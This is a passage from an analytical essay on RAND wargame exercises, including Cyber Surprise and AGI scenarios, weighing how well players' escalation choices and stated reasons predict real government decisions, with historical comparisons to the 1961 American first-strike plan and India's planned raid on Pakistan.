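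RAND's exercises could tilt players in this direction because the scenario describes the danger in detail, but players never live through the result of their recommendations. In Cyber Surprise, they knew that China might strike back but did not have to deal with the retaliation. Some may have been more careful than they would be in a real crisis, because colleagues and researchers were watching and nobody was in danger. How far players escalated is therefore a poor guide to what a government would do. The money at stake in Tingley's experiment is also a poor guide to how strongly governments would react to a shift in power.

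The reasons players gave are more likely to carry over to real decisions. A belief that access is about to disappear makes delay look risky in a real meeting as well as in a simulated one, and officials would bring the same disagreements about AGI. Some of the players in Cyber Surprise had held senior security posts. A real government would have more time and more dissent. American agencies, for example, argued for years over Soviet missiles. In RAND's two scenarios, by contrast, the designers supplied the reports, and players had two hours to question them.

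The exercises also end with advice, which leaders may reject. A game that ended at that stage would have counted the American first-strike plan of 1961 and India's planned raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant as decisions to attack, although neither was carried out.
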